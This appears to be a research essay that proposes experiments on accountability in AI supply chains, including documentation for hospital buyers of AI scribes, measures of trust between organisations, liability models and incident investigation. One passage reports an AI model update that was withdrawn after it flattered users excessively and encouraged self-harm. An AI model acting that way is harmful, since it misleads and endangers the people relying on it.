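Hardly anyone has measured whether shared logs, disclosure rules or formulas for dividing blame help. Deng and colleagues, whose review of industry practice included only two controlled experiments, ask researchers to test new measures inside real organisations instead of judging tools in isolation. The study designs below are suggestions and do not come from the cited works.

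### Which disclosures improve a buyer's choice?

Balayn and colleagues want documentation to suit different readers and to describe the organisations behind an AI system as well as the system itself. Lawmakers who require such documents should know which ones help buyers choose better.

Existing studies mostly ask people what they think of the documents. For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), which concerns vendors' reports on their own products, interviewers asked vendors how much work a factsheet for public buyers would take and whether requiring one would affect their decision to bid. Many people interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) liked the idea of a central body issuing AI labels, though some worried that the measurements would overwhelm ordinary users. Interviews can reveal the work involved and people's objections, but people may like a label that doesn't help them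 choose.

A randomised purchasing exercise would measure how documentation affects which AI scribe hospitals choose. Researchers could build several versions of a scribe and plant known faults in some of them, for instance by fine-tuning one on data without retracted treatments. Hospital purchasing teams would then choose between the versions using written files. Separate coin tosses would decide whether a team receives each of four documents: the name of the base model, the results of a test on retracted treatments, a log of past changes, and a statement of who must correct errors. About half of the teams would see each document, so one experiment could estimate the effect of each.

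Some rounds should offer only scribes that are too faulty to buy. In the market experiment by Erlei and colleagues, accuracy scores helped people choose between AI systems but not decide whether to use one at all. A document might similarly help a hospital find the best scribe on offer without helping it reject them all when none is good enough.

Suppose teams choose well 50% of the time without a document and 70% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 90 independent decisions with the document and 90 without. If each team makes six decisions, and decisions by the same team have a correlation of 0.2, the requirement doubles (1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2) to about 360 decisions, or 60 teams.

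Recruiting 60 purchasing teams would be the main obstacle. The teams would also risk nothing by choosing badly, and the files would be less misleading than real sales material. To make the exercise more realistic, researchers could have people playing the sellers write the files, and pay them for each sale. They should also include products of varying quality, because labels may raise trust only in systems below a certain level of trustworthiness, according to research cited in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*.

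### Measuring trust between organisations

Researchers usually measure trust in an AI system by what users do with its output. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that they use the same measure, such as how often people follow the system's predictions, for both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of conference papers, found that researchers also confuse measuring trust with measuring trustworthiness.

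Counting accepted outputs works even less well as a measure of organisations' trust. Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2024) point out in *An Empirical Exploration of Trust Dynamics in LLM Supply Chains* that an organisation may instead have to decide whether to adopt a product, who can access it, or who makes that decision. They leave open whether such decisions could be used to measure trust. Adoption alone would be a poor measure, because organisations sometimes adopt products they don't trust.

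Experiments on individuals offer some better ideas. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) separately recorded whether people spotted errors in a model's reasoning, whether they agreed with its verdict, and whether they said they would trust it with similar judgements. It treated trust as miscalibrated when someone missed an error and still relied heavily on the model. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) had participants rate a human adviser, an AI assistant and the two as a team. A hospital could likewise rate the seller and the base-model developer separately.

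*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) measures the gap between people's trust in a system and objective indicators of its trustworthiness. The information lay users received about the model's limitations accounted for, on average, only 1.5% to 3.2% of the variation in that gap, depending on the measure of trust.

For organisations, researchers could measure this distance by asking several people at the hospital to each estimate the probability that the seller will keep certain commitments over the next year, such as giving 30 days' notice of a new model or answering a safety question within a week. After a year, researchers would check which commitments the seller kept and calculate each person's Brier score, the average of (*p* − *x*)², where *p* is the estimate and *x* is 1 if the seller kept the commitment and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. If the seller keeps three of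 five commitments, someone who gave each a 90% chance scores (3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81)/5 = 0.33, while someone who gave each 60% scores 0.24.

To help separate trust from a lack of alternatives, researchers could also ask whether the hospital would switch to an equally good scribe if switching were free. The Brier score would still measure only how well the hospital predicts what the seller will do, not whether the hospital believes in the seller's good will.

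Researchers could use scores from many pairs of companies to check whether findings from other industries apply to AI. For example, Balayn and colleagues cite one study in which trust between companies fell as their technology became more complex, because the companies wanted to protect their knowledge.

Companies may not want to tell researchers what they think of their suppliers. Balayn and colleagues expect confidentiality and recruitment to be especially difficult for quantitative studies, and suggest starting with LLM users and AI developers. A seller may also keep its promises better than usual if it knows researchers are watching, so researchers should check commitments that the seller would have to document anyway.

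### Do rules make upstream companies more careful?

A weak safety rule can make a product less safe, as Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show with a model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. In the model, a base-model developer first brings a product to safety level β₀, at a cost of *c*₀β₀². A specialist, such as the scribe's seller, then raises the safety level to β₁, at a cost of *c*₁(β₁ − β₀)². The developer and the specialist share a revenue of *r*β₁.

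Suppose the two companies split the revenue equally, with *r* = 2 and *c*₀ = *c*₁ = 1, so each receives β₁ before costs. Without a rule, each adds 0.5, because adding more safety would cost it more than it would earn. The product's safety level β₁ is then 1, and each company's profit is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

Now suppose a law requires the seller's product to reach a safety level of 0.8, which it already exceeds. The developer can now do nothing and leave the seller to reach 0.8 alone. The developer's profit rises to 0.8, the seller's falls to 0.8 − 0.64 = 0.16, and the product is less safe than before. A second rule requiring the developer to reach 0.5 would restore the old level. Laufer and colleagues also let the two companies bargain over the split, and find that weak rules on specialists alone backfire in a wide range of settings.

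*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a newer economic model in which weak rules do not backfire. One developer sells access to its AI model to several competing firms. Only the firms lose money from accidents, but the developer still has a reason to invest in safety because it can charge more for a safer AI model. It may invest too little, since each firm negotiates its own fee and the developer doesn't receive the full value of an improvement that helps all of them.

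In Tsoy's model, each firm tops up the developer's safety work to a level that suits the firm. If that level is 100 and the developer provides 60, each firm adds 40. If a law makes the developer provide 80, each firm adds only 20 and the total stays at 100. The law would save the firms duplicated work but would make their products safer only if it required more than 100.

Liability also affects investment indirectly. If lawmakers transfer part of the firms' existing liability to the developer, the developer raises its fees to compensate, and nobody's profit or investment changes. New liability gives companies a reason to invest, but it also makes the market less profitable. Total investment rises and falls with the product of two quantities: the accident costs that more safety work could remove, and the gap between the highest price a customer would pay and the costs that safety work cannot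 reduce. If new liability raises the removable costs by 50% and shrinks the gap by 10%, the product rises by 35% (1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35). If it raises the removable costs by 25% but halves the gap, the product falls by 37.5%.

This result complicates the common argument, made in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), that a party may invest too little in prevention if a rule leaves it without exposure to liability. Higher fees can give a developer a reason to invest even without liability, and can also let it pass liability on. Tsoy's model can't show whether small firms suffer more than large ones, because it treats all firms as identical. It also excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that regulators enforce the rules perfectly.

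For technical reasons, an upstream rule may also not have its intended effect downstream. Hopkins and colleagues trained more than 10,000 image classifiers to study what happens when a developer imposes a fairness requirement on a base model and another company fine-tunes it. The second company can undo the requirement, but the stronger the original requirement, the worse the trade-off between accuracy and fairness in the fine-tuned models. A regulator that tested only the base model would miss both effects.

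Researchers could use the staggered dates in the EU's AI Act to test these predictions. The rules for high-risk systems will apply to stand-alone systems eight months before they apply to those built into regulated products. Researchers could run the same tests on both groups before the first date and again during those eight months. Suppose the error rate falls from 6% to 4% in stand-alone systems and from 6% to 5% in the others. If both groups would have improved equally without the rules, the rules account for one percentage point of the fall in stand-alone systems.

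Researchers should also test the base models and collect data on access fees, liability caps, indemnities and insurance premiums. If base models make as many errors as before but small sellers pay higher fees or give more indemnities, the rules have mostly moved the risk to those sellers. Scribes sold under the old rules could serve as a baseline for studying the new product liability directive if researchers test them before the next update.

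The hardest problem is that one base model may serve both the regulated group and the comparison group. If the developer improves it because of the rules, the comparison group improves too, and the study underestimates the effect. Comparing developers that sell mainly in the EU with those that don't would help a little. Companies may also act before a rule applies, because staff use expected regulation to argue for money and time, as Deng and colleagues found. They also found that start-ups struggle more than large companies to support this work, so researchers should report results by company size.

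In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), mock jurors shifted some of the blame from an AI system to the person using it. The victim may then receive less if each defendant pays only its own share, because the user may be unable to pay. The paper recommends joint and several liability for careless companies and users in such cases. Its results suggest that jurors would not find an innocent company at fault just to make sure the victim gets paid.

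### How quickly can several companies find a fault?

Investigators need records from several companies, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends keeping activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used. It also recommends that governments build up expertise in finding the causes of incidents and require companies to share key data. Ojewale and colleagues' software shows that companies can keep linked logs, but it does not show how much time these would save.

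An exercise could measure this. Organisers would assemble groups of five companies, with each company responsible for one stage of a working scribe. Some groups, chosen at random, would have linked logs, and the others would have only their ordinary records. The organisers would secretly introduce a fault at one stage, then send the seller a complaint from an invented hospital. They would measure how long each group took to identify the right stage and correct the fault, and how often groups blamed the wrong company.

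A group that guesses has a one in five chance of naming the right stage, so each group should face several faults. Some rounds should have two faults that cause harm only in combination, and others should have no fault in the scribe, only a mistake by the doctor. If a group hasn't found the fault after ten days, researchers should record its time as "more than ten days", because leaving the group out would make slow methods look faster than they are.

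The groups should also differ in what they may share. Hopkins and colleagues studied companies that cannot examine one another's models and instead pass on explanations of how small changes to the input affect the output. Each explanation contains some error, and combining them can magnify it. If *E* is the expected squared error in the explanation from the furthest upstream company, then in a chain of *d* companies the error at the end is at most

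*C*₃^(*d*−1) *E* + *C*₄(1 + *C*₃ + … + *C*₃^(*d*−2)),

where *C*₃ and *C*₄ are constants that depend on the models and on how noisy the explanations are. With *C*₃ = 2, *C*₄ = 1, *E* = 1 and five companies, the limit is 16 + 15 = 31. In simulations with small neural networks, combined explanations also became less accurate as the chain grew. Some groups in the exercise should therefore exchange only explanations, while others let an investigator query every model directly.

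Companies may cooperate in an exercise because they face no penalty for being at fault. The organisers could make the exercise more realistic by withholding part of the fee from the company responsible, which would give that company a reason to stall. They should also plant the fault on an unannounced day, since people who expect a fault will search harder than usual. The main obstacle is probably legal, because a company's lawyers may fear that the exercise will reveal a real weakness that a claimant could later use in court. Purpose-built models and invented patients would reduce that risk.

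### Who can demand answers from a stronger company?

Good records don't help a hospital if the base-model developer can ignore its questions. Cobbe and colleagues want accountability research to address the economic power of the few large providers that many supply chains depend on. Balayn and colleagues call for explicit study of how power affects trust. Aviation and medicines also have long supply chains, as well as ways to get answers from powerful companies.

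*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) describes how the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can visit the site of a major air accident in the United States, read flight logs and maintenance records, and interview staff. The victims don't need any bargaining power over the airline. The board can't make rules, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can. After the crash of Colgan Air flight 3407 in 2009, the FAA raised the minimum experience for co-pilots to 1,500 flying hours. An accident can therefore lead to a rule, but the rule may not address its cause, since both Colgan pilots already had more than 1,500 hours.

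Aviation also protects people who report problems. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, manages the US reporting system, according to *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026). *Beyond Training* (2026) recommends that AI incident reporting follow aviation in keeping reports separate from liability, and investigators separate from both operators and regulators. It warns that otherwise operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

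In the medicines industry, the law helps small buyers deal with large suppliers. A company that makes finished medicines in the EU must audit the makers of its active ingredients. Suppliers have a reason to grant access, because one that refused every audit would lose its EU customers. Manufacturers must also keep batch records, so that they can find and recall affected products.

These arrangements helped in 2018, when European authorities recalled many brands of valsartan, a blood-pressure drug. The active ingredient from one Chinese manufacturer, Zhejiang Huahai, contained NDMA, a probable carcinogen. The European Medicines Agency linked the impurity to a 2012 change in the manufacturing process. The authorities used the records to find the affected products, but audits and routine tests had missed the impurity for about six years because nobody was looking for it. Compulsory audits of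 AI developers could miss an unexpected fault in the same way.

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) describes two other American approaches. One is a vaccine injury fund, which makes about 60% of its awards through settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar fund could pay the scribe's patient quickly, but nobody would have to explain what went wrong. The other is the law on cleaning up polluted sites, which makes each contributor liable for its share unless it can show otherwise. If AI law shifted the burden of proof in this way, the base-model developer would need good records to defend itself, and the hospital would have less need to ask for them.

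Several features of AI make these arrangements hard to copy. Air accidents are easy to notice, whereas AI may cause many small harms that nobody connects. International aviation rules require the national agency to investigate an "accident" or a "serious incident", but not an ordinary "incident", according to *A Practical Approach to using Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2025). A similar threshold for AI might exclude a single false note from investigation, even if thousands of other notes contained the same error. *From Incidents to Insights* says that AI incident databases cover many industries and have no investigators like aviation's.

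Recalls are also harder. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. A record of a base model's training data doesn't show how much any one dataset contributed to an error, whereas a batch number identifies which packs contain a bad ingredient.

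The "blind" trust in distant companies that Balayn and colleagues accept resembles airline passengers' trust in engine makers, which is reasonable largely because regulators and investigators can inspect what passengers can't. If hospitals have to trust a base-model developer blindly, the case for outside checks is stronger. Balayn and colleagues also suggest compulsory audits of upstream organisations and of the signals those organisations use to appear trustworthy.

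An experiment could show how much the sender of a safety question affects whether an AI developer answers it. Researchers would collect questions that hospitals want answered, such as whether a base model's training data included medical recordings. They would randomly assign each question to a single hospital, a group of 50 hospitals or a regulator, which would send it to the developer. They would then compare the share of questions from each type of sender that received a specific, checkable answer within 30 days.

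The experiment would need a regulator that agrees to take part and to send questions assigned to it at random. The few large developers might also notice the experiment and answer everyone more carefully. If the group of hospitals got answers as often as the regulator, joint purchasing might be enough to get answers. If only the regulator got them, hospitals would need an outside inspector to ask on their behalf.
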